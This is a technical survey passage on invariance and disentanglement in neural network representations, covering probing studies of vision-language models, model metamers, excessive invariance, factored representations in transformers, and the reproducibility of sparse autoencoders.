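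Besides total information, the study measured information about one particular variable, the identity of the current token. In better models, a smaller share of the representation was devoted to this token and a larger share to the tokens just before it. But the current token helps to predict the next one, so it isn't a nuisance variable, and the study didn't test whether the models dropped factors such as tense or topic. With stretches of three or four tokens, information about the input and information about the target fell together. A total can also miss changes in specific information. In the Llama and Gemma 3 families, training after the main phase increased preference information but barely changed the information about the input.

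### What the answer reveals about the image

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested named factors directly in *What do your logits know?*. They showed three vision-language models images of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then trained linear classifiers to predict properties of the scene from both the model's hidden layers and its logits as it produced the answer. Logits are the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens. The table gives accuracies for one of the models, LLaVA-7B.

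| Property of the object in question | Guessing | Best hidden layer | Top 2 logits | Top logits, two per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Shape | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Material | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Size | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The last column uses between 66 and 82 logits, depending on the model. The question always included the shape, but included other properties only when they were needed to identify the object. The classifiers could also predict the properties the question left out, though less accurately. Even the number of other objects could be predicted from hidden layers, with an average error of 0.66 compared with 2.00 for guessing.

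The hidden layers kept information about several factors that the answer didn't require, even though the model had already received the question. Only the top two logits, for "yes" and "no", had lost nearly all of them. Part of that loss may be due to the test, since a linear classifier can't easily separate eight colours using two numbers. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that the top two logits still predict image noise with high accuracy, but on these images the prediction error was only about 23% lower than the baseline.

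LLaVA-7B's hidden layers predicted whether a person was present in ordinary photographs with 94% accuracy when the question was about something else. The top two logits did no better than chance, but two logits per layer reached 84%. These results suggest that such a model keeps more than its current answer needs. They don't contradict Achille and Soatto's theorem, because the model's training covers many kinds of question. A sphere's size, for example, is irrelevant to whether the sphere is there, but it matters if the next question is about size.

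## Which invariances trained classifiers learn

Unlike a vision-language model, an image classifier has only one task. If its representation were minimal, it would be equally invariant in every class to all variables that are independent of the label. People might still notice changes in some of those variables.

### Irrelevant features

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested which features a network keeps, using 100,000 images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify the shape, the texture or the colour on images in which the three features were independent. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict all three features from its upper layers. Each feature had seven values in this test, so guessing would give 14.3% accuracy.

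A linear classifier predicted colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights, and it predicted shape and texture better than chance (14.3%). Training a network to classify one feature made that feature easier to predict, unless accuracy was already 100%. The other two features became harder to predict than before training, but accuracy stayed above chance. So training removed some of the irrelevant information, but none of these networks was minimal.

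The irrelevant features were also harder to predict from later layers, which fits Achille and Soatto's argument that stacked layers lose information about nuisances. But prediction accuracy also declined from layer to layer in the untrained AlexNet, so at least part of this loss comes from the architecture rather than learning.

*Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) presents a way to visualize a classifier's invariances. An autoencoder first turns the image into a code that retains nearly all of its information. An invertible network then splits this code into the classifier's representation z and a remainder v that is independent of z, much as Achille and Soatto split an input into label and nuisance. Keeping z fixed and drawing new values of v produces images that differ only in ways that leave z unchanged.

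Rombach and colleagues applied this to a network learning to classify digits in random colours. Early in training, the network responded to the colours of the digit and the background, and later mainly to the digit. In FaceNet, a face-recognition network, deeper layers were increasingly invariant to pose, but glasses stayed visible in samples from every layer. FaceNet apparently treats glasses as part of a person's identity, perhaps because people who wear glasses in one photograph usually wear them in others. If so, glasses carry information about identity and are not a nuisance in the formal sense, even though anyone can take them off.

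### When two features predict the label

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well, for example because every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange. After training, one of the two features was always much easier to predict from the network's layers. Colour was easier to predict than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In AlexNet, training sometimes made the less predictable feature harder to predict than before, although it determined the label perfectly.

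A network can even rely more on the worse of two predictors. In another experiment, the inputs were 32-bit strings. Half of the bits held an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half held a hard feature, which depends on an exclusive-or and needs at least one hidden layer. When the hard feature matched the binary label 90% of the time and the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, a small network still relied more on the easy one.

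The information bottleneck can't explain why the network relies on the easy feature. If both values of each feature are equally common, keeping either feature takes 1 bit of information about the input. The hard feature leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label and the easy one leaves 0.72, so keeping only the hard feature gives a lower bottleneck loss at every β. The network's reliance on the easy feature must come from how easily gradient descent finds each feature, which the bottleneck loss does not measure.

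The hard feature was reliably decodable only when the network was using it. But a classifier could predict a single input bit from the last hidden layer with about 80% accuracy even when the feature that bit belonged to was useless for the task. The network had kept some information about the hard feature's input bits without computing the feature itself.

Which feature is easy depends on the data. Shape took precedence over texture in these images, but networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to classify objects by texture, while people use shape. Rombach and colleagues saw this texture bias in a standard ResNet-50. When they gave it a patch of pure texture, the images generated from its representation showed whole objects of the matching class. A ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures relied on shape.

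### Large and small classes

Rotation affects every letter of an alphabet in the same way, so a network that learns to ignore it in common letters should also ignore it in rare ones. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022), using Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters. They removed images until the largest of the 49 classes had 4,828 examples and the smallest had 5. They made three versions of the data, one with random rotations, one with varying background brightness and one with thicker or thinner strokes.

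To measure invariance, they applied a new random transformation to a test image and computed the KL divergence between the network's predicted class probabilities before and after. The average divergence is zero if the network ignores the transformation. In all three versions, it was much higher for small classes. Showing the network rare characters more often late in training reduced the problem but did not remove it. The trend also appeared when every class had the same number of original images and the large classes only had more transformed copies of them. So the small classes mainly lacked variety in the transformations.

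If a network represented rotation as a separate factor, with the angle in one block of coordinates, r, and the character's upright form in another, c, rotating a character would change only r, whether the character was common or rare. A final layer that used only c would then ignore rotation in every class. The results suggest instead that the networks learned what each common character looks like at many angles.

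This argument is not conclusive, because Zhou and colleagues measured the network's output, and the failure could come from its final layer. That layer has separate weights for each class, and five examples may be too few for it to learn to ignore r. Five random angles all fall within the same half-circle 31% of the time, and when they do, the angle helps predict the class in the training data. The output could therefore depend on rotation even if the hidden layers keep it separate.

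The data did contain enough information to learn some of these transformations in a general form. Zhou and colleagues trained an image-to-image network, without class labels, to generate variations of a given image. It learned to vary background brightness and stroke width, even for characters from the smallest class. They did not try rotation, and they knew of no such model that had learned it. Adding the generated images to the training data made classifiers more invariant and more accurate on rare classes.

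### When invariance transfers

Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) report experiments in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* that seem to support the opposite conclusion. They pasted photographs of objects onto nature scenes and trained each network to recognise the objects under one of 18 types of transformation, such as rotation, blur or a change of hue. They measured sensitivity as the distance between the representations of two images that differ only in the transformation, divided by the average distance between the representations of any two images. Lower values mean more invariance.

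| Test images | Transformation used in training | Other transformations | Network trained without transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The networks ignored a familiar transformation almost as well on new objects as on those they were trained on, whereas in the earlier study five examples of a rare character were not enough to learn the invariance. The balance of the training data may explain the difference. One character made up 61% of Zhou and colleagues' training images, so a network could do well by memorising the rotated forms of a few characters. Speicher and colleagues showed every training object equally often, which makes a general solution more useful. They also measured invariance in a hidden layer rather than in the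 output.

Speicher and colleagues then tested how much the right invariances help on a new task. They trained networks on 30 objects under three types of transformation, froze them, and trained a new final layer to recognise 30 other objects. Networks trained with the new task's transformations did much better than networks trained with three others. Matching the transformations mattered more than the choice of architecture, and more than increasing the training set from 1,000 to 500,000 images. On the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the amount of training data mattered at least as much as the match. Extra invariances did no harm as long as the new task didn't depend on the ignored factor, but accuracy dropped quickly when a necessary invariance was missing.

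They also pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs to create a case where invariance does harm. They trained networks to classify the photographs, then retrained only the final layer to name the pasted object, a task where guessing gives 10% accuracy. A network first trained on plain photographs reached 56%, but one first trained on photographs with pasted objects reached only 15%, because it had learned to ignore the objects. A classifier may therefore keep more information about an irrelevant factor that was absent from its training than about one that varied throughout it.

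Even so, the second network's representation contained information about the objects. When they appeared on a black background, a new final layer could classify them with 100% accuracy. On ordinary photographs, their effect on the representation was too small, compared with the photograph's, for the layer to classify them as accurately.

Networks intended for many uses may avoid some of these losses. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested several vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They included CLIP, which learns to match images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels. The large models' representations kept enough information about pose to solve a test that used pairs of objects rendered from different viewpoints. Training a classifier only to name objects would not require it to keep that information.

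### Metamers

All these tests cover factors that a researcher chose in advance. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for invariances without choosing a factor first. A *model metamer* is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at some layer of a network. They made each one by starting from white noise and changing the pixels with gradient descent until the activations matched. If people share all of a network's invariances, a metamer of a dog photograph should still look like a dog to them.

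People sorted metamers from ten object-recognition networks into 16 categories. They recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and for the last layers they did little better than guessing. Many of these images looked like noise, although the networks classified them the same way as the originals. Speech-recognition networks gave similar results, as did four vision networks trained without labels. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found extreme invariance in networks that process graphs too (*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*).

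Training on images with altered textures makes networks rely more on shape, but it did not make their metamers easier for people to recognise. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly even after an attacker has changed them slightly to cause errors, did make metamers easier to recognise. However, people still recognised the late-layer metamers of these networks less well than natural images.

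A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, so a network with 1,000 outputs must give the same output for many different images. The existence of metamers is therefore unsurprising, but it matters how strange the matching images look. Metamers also don't contradict Achille and Soatto's theorem, because the theorem concerns averages over the data. A network could ignore exactly the right factors in every photograph and still classify some patterns of noise as dogs.

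Other networks also tended to misclassify the metamers that people couldn't recognise, so Feather and colleagues concluded that many of these invariances are peculiar to one network. If so, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adjusting each image to several networks in turn. Late-layer metamers made with four convolutional networks stayed recognisable to networks that weren't used to make them, but those made with four vision transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition in other networks, not in people, so their results don't show directly which invariances people share.

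### Stretching the image instead

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) gave a more favourable picture of late layers using a different search method, Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS). SnS moves an image as far as possible from a reference image, with distance measured in a chosen layer, while trying to keep one unit's response, such as the output for "cup", close to its response to the reference. An image generator trained on natural images proposes the candidates, which discourages noise.

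When the method measured distance in pixels, the images changed mainly in brightness and contrast. They changed mainly in texture and colour when it used a middle layer, and mainly in pose or the number of objects when it used a late layer. These are factors a person would name, though Tausani and colleagues describe their labels as approximate.

Twenty-five people then sorted such images into 12 categories. For a standard ResNet-50, they recognised the late-layer images more often than the middle-layer or pixel-space ones. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the order was reversed, although its images were easier to recognise overall. For a vision transformer, the pixel-space images were again the hardest to recognise.

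The two methods use a late layer differently, which may explain why the SnS result for standard networks seems to contradict the metamer study. A late-layer metamer matches the activations in that layer, so it can reveal anything the network has discarded up to that point. SnS makes the late-layer activations as different as possible and preserves only the output unit's response, so it tests what the last few steps discard. The pixel-space version of SnS is closer to a late-layer metamer, and its images for the standard network were also hard to recognise.

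Tausani and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. Their results suggest that the last steps of a standard network ignore sensible changes such as pose, and that the stranger invariances arise earlier. However, the match is looser than for metamers. In one test on the adversarially trained network, the unit's response fell by a third on average.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) measured which image changes people, rather than networks, ignore. The researchers altered photographs along directions defined by early, middle or late features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Participants saw the original and the altered image, then said which one a third image matched. The researchers adjusted the size of the alteration based on these answers until it was just large enough to notice. People were less sensitive to changes in the early features than in the late ones, and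 Kamao and colleagues conclude that early layers match human vision less well.

This is compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that the mismatch grows in late layers. Their metamers reveal changes that people notice but a network is invariant to, and early layers are invariant to very little. Kamao and colleagues found the opposite kind of change, one that alters early-layer responses but that people overlook. People also did different tasks in the two studies, naming a category in one and detecting any visible difference in the other.

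### Excessive invariance

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that a classifier can ignore the main object in an image. It used an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. On ImageNet, the first 1,000 numbers, zₛ, are the class scores, and the classification doesn't use the rest, zₙ. The network's error rate was 29.5%, about the same as a ResNet-18's 30.4%.

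Because the network is invertible, combining zₛ from one image with zₙ from another and running the network backwards produces an image that looks like the second but has exactly the class scores of the first. A gradient-based search also produced images like this for an ordinary ResNet-152, so the problem isn't specific to invertible networks.

Jacobsen and colleagues call a change to an image a nuisance if a person would still give the image the same label, and semantic if the person would give it a different one. Achille and Soatto define a nuisance using only the statistics of the data, so a network can satisfy their definition and still ignore a semantic change.

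The paper attributes the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which trains zₛ to predict the label but does not constrain zₙ. In the earlier example, where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, zₛ can encode the background and zₙ the animal's shape, and the loss is as low as it would be if the two were swapped.

Jacobsen and colleagues therefore added a second classifier that predicts the label from zₙ, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the label into zₛ. A minimal representation needs only one of two redundant clues, but the new loss encourages the network to use both.

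They prove that if zₙ carries no information about the label in training, zₛ remains fully informative after the data change, under two assumptions. The change must not make zₙ informative by itself, and knowing zₙ must not make zₛ more informative than zₛ is alone. The second assumption rules out a network in which zₛ records the background and zₙ records only whether the shape matches it. Shape and background always match in training, so zₙ is constant and the second classifier fails, as the new loss requires, but the network would still classify a cow on sand as a camel.

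Adversarial training can make this kind of error more common. It teaches a network to give the same answer for every image within a small distance of a training image, but a small change in pixels can alter what an image shows. Removing a short stroke can turn an 8 into a 3. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that adversarially trained classifiers missed such changes more often than ordinary ones. Yet adversarial training also made Feather and colleagues' metamers easier to recognise. It can remove some strange invariances far from the training images while adding harmful ones close to them, because it defines what to ignore by pixel distance rather than by factors such as shape or lighting.

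## Separate factors in networks not trained to separate them

Trained classifiers often keep information they don't need to predict their labels. An ordinary loss doesn't specify how to arrange this information. A network could therefore mix the factors of variation in any way that its later layers can undo, but some networks keep them separate.

### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

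The clearest example comes from Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token in artificial sequences, each generated by five hidden processes together. At every step, each process changed its hidden state and emitted a symbol. Three processes had three possible symbols and two had four, which makes 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Shai and colleagues gave each combination an arbitrary number, and the network received only these numbers.

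To predict well, the network has to track what the past tokens reveal about the hidden states. For one process this takes two numbers, much as two of three probabilities determine the third. The joint state of all five processes has 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, so tracking it takes 242 numbers. Tracking each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10.

The smaller code loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the token is known, the belief about each process can be updated independently of the others. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ that updates the joint belief after token x must then be a tensor product of five smaller matrices, one per process. The processes may still influence each other through the symbols they emit. In one experiment, each process depended on all the earlier ones in a chain, and the network still learned a factored code.

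Random errors in the tokens break conditional independence. Suppose two hidden switches are each on half the time, and a token reports the state of both, but a random token replaces half of these reports. After the token for "both on", there is a 50% chance that the report was genuine, so the probability that both switches are on is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Each switch is on with probability 0.75, and a code that stored only these two numbers would imply a probability of 0.75² = 0.56 for both. The switches are correlated because the token either reports both states correctly or is random, and a factored code can't represent this correlation.

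With the five independent processes and no errors, the network's activations at first needed about 100 dimensions to explain 95% of their variance. After training they needed 11, whereas the joint code would have needed 135. The main network was 120 units wide, too narrow for the full joint code, but networks up to 480 units wide gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues also varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, to find the directions that respond to that process. The dimensions of the five sets of directions added up to 14, but together the sets spanned 12, so they were nearly but not exactly orthogonal. The separation was already present in the table that turns each token number into a vector, which had about 12 important directions, just enough to record all five symbols separately.

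They then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that a factored code would predict less accurately than a joint one. At every error rate, the network's representation first collapsed to the factored code, with about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. It stayed there when errors were few, but when there were more it slowly expanded and recovered the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring. Another possibility is that the network learns the patterns that reduce the loss most before it learns subtler ones, such as the correlations between processes.

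Keeping a separate belief about each factor can reduce accuracy when the factors interact strongly. Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, measured this loss on a task where observations depend on combinations of hidden variables. Fully trained recurrent networks matched the accuracy of the best joint inference. Echo state networks, which have fixed random recurrent connections, did only as well as an observer who tracks each variable separately. Trained networks are therefore not limited to representing separate beliefs, at least when their training target is the optimal belief, as it was here.

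In the transformers, each process had its own plane in activation space, but these planes need not line up with individual units. A network could therefore separate the processes almost perfectly and still score close to zero on a measure such as the mutual information gap. The result fits the symmetry-based definition of disentanglement better than the β-VAE's ideal of one factor per coordinate.

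The data were also synthetic, with a known number of simple processes. Nobody has a list of the processes behind ordinary text, and they may not be conditionally independent. Recurrent networks gave partly similar results, but the variance was spread more gradually over the dimensions in wider networks.

### Many tasks at once

A network may represent factors separately because it has to answer many questions about the same situation. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) analyses a network that receives a series of noisy observations of a hidden point, such as an object's position, and must decide which side of each of several boundaries the point lies on.

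Suppose the network assigns an 84% probability to a point lying to the right of a vertical line through the origin. With Gaussian noise, its best estimate is then one standard deviation to the right of the line, so x = 1 in those units. If it also assigns a 97.7% probability to the point lying above the diagonal x + y = 0, the estimate is two standard deviations from that line. This gives x + y = 2.8, so y = 1.8. Accurate probabilities for two boundaries therefore determine both coordinates, although neither task was to estimate y.

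The theorem assumes that the network's probabilities are optimal and that the task boundaries are flat in the space of hidden factors. It also assumes at least as many tasks as factors, with boundaries in enough different directions to span the space. If the output layer uses a sigmoid or similar function, a linear map can then approximately recover the best estimate of the factors from the network's state. The observations must be noisy, because without noise every probability would be 0 or 1 and contain no information about distance from the boundary.

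Vafidis and colleagues tested this by training recurrent networks on points in a plane. They fitted a linear map from the network's state to the coordinates using three quadrants, and it predicted the coordinates in the fourth with a median R² of 0.96, compared with 0.97 when they fitted it on all four. In higher dimensions, recovery was poor with fewer tasks than factors and improved once there were enough tasks. Transformers needed fewer tasks than recurrent networks and represented the factors in nearly orthogonal directions.

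Individual units in both kinds of network responded to several factors. The theory doesn't favour the named axes as directions in the representation either. With many random boundaries, x + y and x − y are as easy to recover as x and y, and their directions are as orthogonal. Training on many tasks can make a network represent the whole plane accurately, but a person decides which axes to call the factors.

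### A single classification task

Classification can be enough even with only one label per image, according to Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. Their model represents the factors behind each image as a point z on a sphere. Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and its images cluster around that centre with density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), where a larger κ means tighter clusters. If the classes are equally common, then for any two classes c and c′

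log p(c|x) − log p(c′|x) = κ(v_c − v_c′) · z.

A classifier with the lowest possible cross-entropy must output these differences, and its last layer computes them as linear functions of the representation f(x). This gives one equation for each pair of classes. If the centres point in enough different directions, solving the equations shows that f(x) is a linear function of z. The argument resembles the one for time-contrastive learning, with class labels in place of time segments.

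The theorem also requires that different factor values never produce the same image, and that training reaches the global optimum. In simulations with five dimensions and 100 classes, a linear map recovered the factors with an R² of 0.998. The R² fell to 0.82 with 20 dimensions, and to 0.66 with five dimensions and much tighter clusters.

Reizinger and colleagues also trained a convolutional network to classify shapes in dSprites. Linear predictions of each position coordinate from the network's representation had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, compared with 0.92 for predictions from raw pixels. For size, the correlations were 0.92 from the representation and 0.62 from pixels.

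The theorem can't explain these results, however, because shape is independent of position and size in dSprites, so the difference between two class probabilities contains no information about either. Three classes could also determine at most two dimensions. More likely, the network computed position and size, or kept them from earlier layers, without needing them for the label. Hermann and Lampinen found similarly unneeded information in their classifiers.

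On photographs, linear classifiers could predict most of the human-annotated factors with better than chance accuracy. But a linear map can mix every factor with every other, so these results show that the factors are easy to extract but don't show that the network stores them separately.

### The range of combinations

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for individual units to specialise. Its model network receives the factors, encodes them linearly and must reconstruct them exactly, while minimising the energy of its activity and weights. A unit's activity, like a neuron's firing rate, can't be negative. Without that limit, rotating the code would not change the energy. The limit favours particular axes, much as coordinate-wise noise does in a VAE.

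Suppose two uncorrelated factors, s₁ and s₂, each average zero and range from −1 to 1. A mixed unit could encode s₁ + s₂ + b, where the offset b keeps the unit's activity from going below zero. If both factors can reach −1 at the same time, b must be 2, which adds b² = 4 to the average squared activity. Two separate units need offsets of 1 each, which add 1² + 1² = 2 in total, so separating the factors takes less activity.

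If the data leave out enough of all four corners of the square that the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit needs an offset of only 1.2. This adds 1.44, so mixing gives a lower total. In this example, separate units are better exactly when the smallest convex region containing the data encloses a circle of radius 1. For correlated factors, the circle becomes an ellipse.

The best code therefore depends mainly on which extreme combinations occur, and less on how often they occur. If they all occur, the best code separates the factors, however strongly they are correlated. In one experiment by Dorrell and colleagues, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed. Roth and colleagues used the same idea when they penalised missing combinations of coordinate values instead of dependence between coordinates.

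The pattern also held roughly in nonlinear networks. One network received images with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and where it was within that region. Hidden units separated the two answers only when the researchers penalised energy and prevented negative activity. Removing corner combinations of the two answers caused much more mixing than correlating the answers while keeping every combination.

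Ordinary networks meet these conditions only in part. The outputs of ReLU units can't be negative, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, limits the energy of the weights. But in the linear theory, the penalty on the energy of the activity separates the factors, and most training doesn't include that penalty. The network in the theory also receives the factors directly, or labels for them, so the theory explains how a network arranges factors but not how it discovers them in images.

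### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network's outputs may reveal little about how it arranges its knowledge. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues propose that conventional training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if it splits what should be one concept into several disconnected versions, and entangled if things that should be separate affect each other.

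Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw one image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Plotting a hidden unit's activity at every pixel shows exactly what that unit computes.

Visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved thousands of these networks by choosing which images to breed from. Kumar and colleagues converted one that drew a skull into an ordinary layered network with the same output. They then trained a randomly initialised network with the same architecture by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two images looked identical.

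In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and distinct units corresponded to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorted the image with no recognisable pattern. Changing the evolved network's weights in random directions also altered the image in meaningful ways, so the contrast did not depend on changing one weight at a time. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for two other images and with ReLU units.

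This shows that a network can match its training target everywhere without separating the parts a person would name. But the two networks differed in many ways besides the use of gradient descent. The evolved network started small and grew, and people selected its ancestors without aiming for a skull. The trained network had only one image to copy, so mouth size never varied in its training data, whereas Shai and colleagues trained on many combinations of their five processes.

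Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain and say that other uses of gradient descent might avoid the problem. Their first example from a language model is GPT-3, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that it used different mechanisms for the same sum. Newer models make fewer such errors, but correct answers can't rule out a fractured representation, as the skull shows, so testing the hypothesis in a large model requires examining its internal computations.

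### Sparsity in place of independence

If a network mixes its factors across units, a second network might be able to separate them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this with a language model's activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual design. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z, whose coordinates are called features, and a linear decoder rebuilds x as a sum of feature directions. One version minimises

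‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another keeps only the K largest features and sets the rest to zero. The assumption is that a large body of text covers many concepts but any one passage involves only a few.

For example, suppose three concepts point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and each input contains exactly one of them. An SAE with these three directions needs one active feature per input. If we rotate the SAE's directions by 45 degrees, every input needs two active features, and the sum of their activities for a vector of length 1 rises from 1 to 1.93, so sparsity selects the original directions.

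Independence would be the wrong requirement here because no two of the three concepts occur together. If they are equally common, the correct code has a total correlation of 1.17 bits, whereas independence requires zero. The three concepts also fit into two dimensions, where at most two directions can be mutually orthogonal.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that a sparse code is unique under three assumptions. They assume that each activation is exactly a sum of at most K feature directions with nonnegative coefficients, that a sparse code can be recovered from the activation, and that the data include sufficiently varied coefficients for every combination of K features. Under these assumptions, any smaller set of directions that also describes every activation exactly must use at least 2K features for some inputs. They also prove that an SAE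 too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones, provided that no two features always occur together and training comes close enough to the best possible loss.

These assumptions suit concepts that are usually absent, such as tennis or the Byzantine Empire, better than they suit the factors in dSprites, where every sprite has a position and a size. They also don't fit the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained, where all five processes were always active and each needed a whole plane. An SAE might split such a plane into many features without finding the process behind it.

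### Whether SAEs find the same features twice

If the features come from the model and not from chance in training the SAE, different SAEs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different features, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. The features a VAE learns can also depend on its random seed.

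The disagreement may be less serious than it seems. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs across seeds, models, layers and sizes. The features that recurred carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial textual patterns. These unstable features fell within low-dimensional subspaces that recurred, so SAEs trained from different seeds often seem to use different axes for the same subspace. This resembles the rotation problem in VAEs, but it mainly affects the less important part of the code.

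Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested whether SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different data, learn the same directions, using two models that turn passages of text into vectors. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Larger SAEs also separated some mixed features. One feature in a small SAE responded to mathematical transforms, the Transformers films and electrical transformers, while the largest SAE had separate features for them.

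They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never be this close. But an equal mixture of two orthogonal features has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match with either. A match therefore shows that two SAEs learned related directions, but not that either one isolated a single factor.

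Ghosh and colleagues applied the same threshold, but to both the encoder and the decoder. They trained SAEs on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the share of features that matched for two SAE designs.

| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
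| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

An SAE trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed almost as well as the full SAE, and one trained on 25 million came closer still, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found reproducible features. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matching features had the same index in both SAEs. This suggests that the runs shared a random starting point, so SAEs with different starting points might agree less.

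Reproducible features also need not match the factors a person has in mind. Researchers usually ask a language model to name each feature from the texts that activate it most. Some names are familiar concepts, such as climate change, but others are odd, such as "Something that ends in 'it'". In a test with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the language model's own activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues, who review this test, argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for, for example when searching for what makes readers click on a headline.
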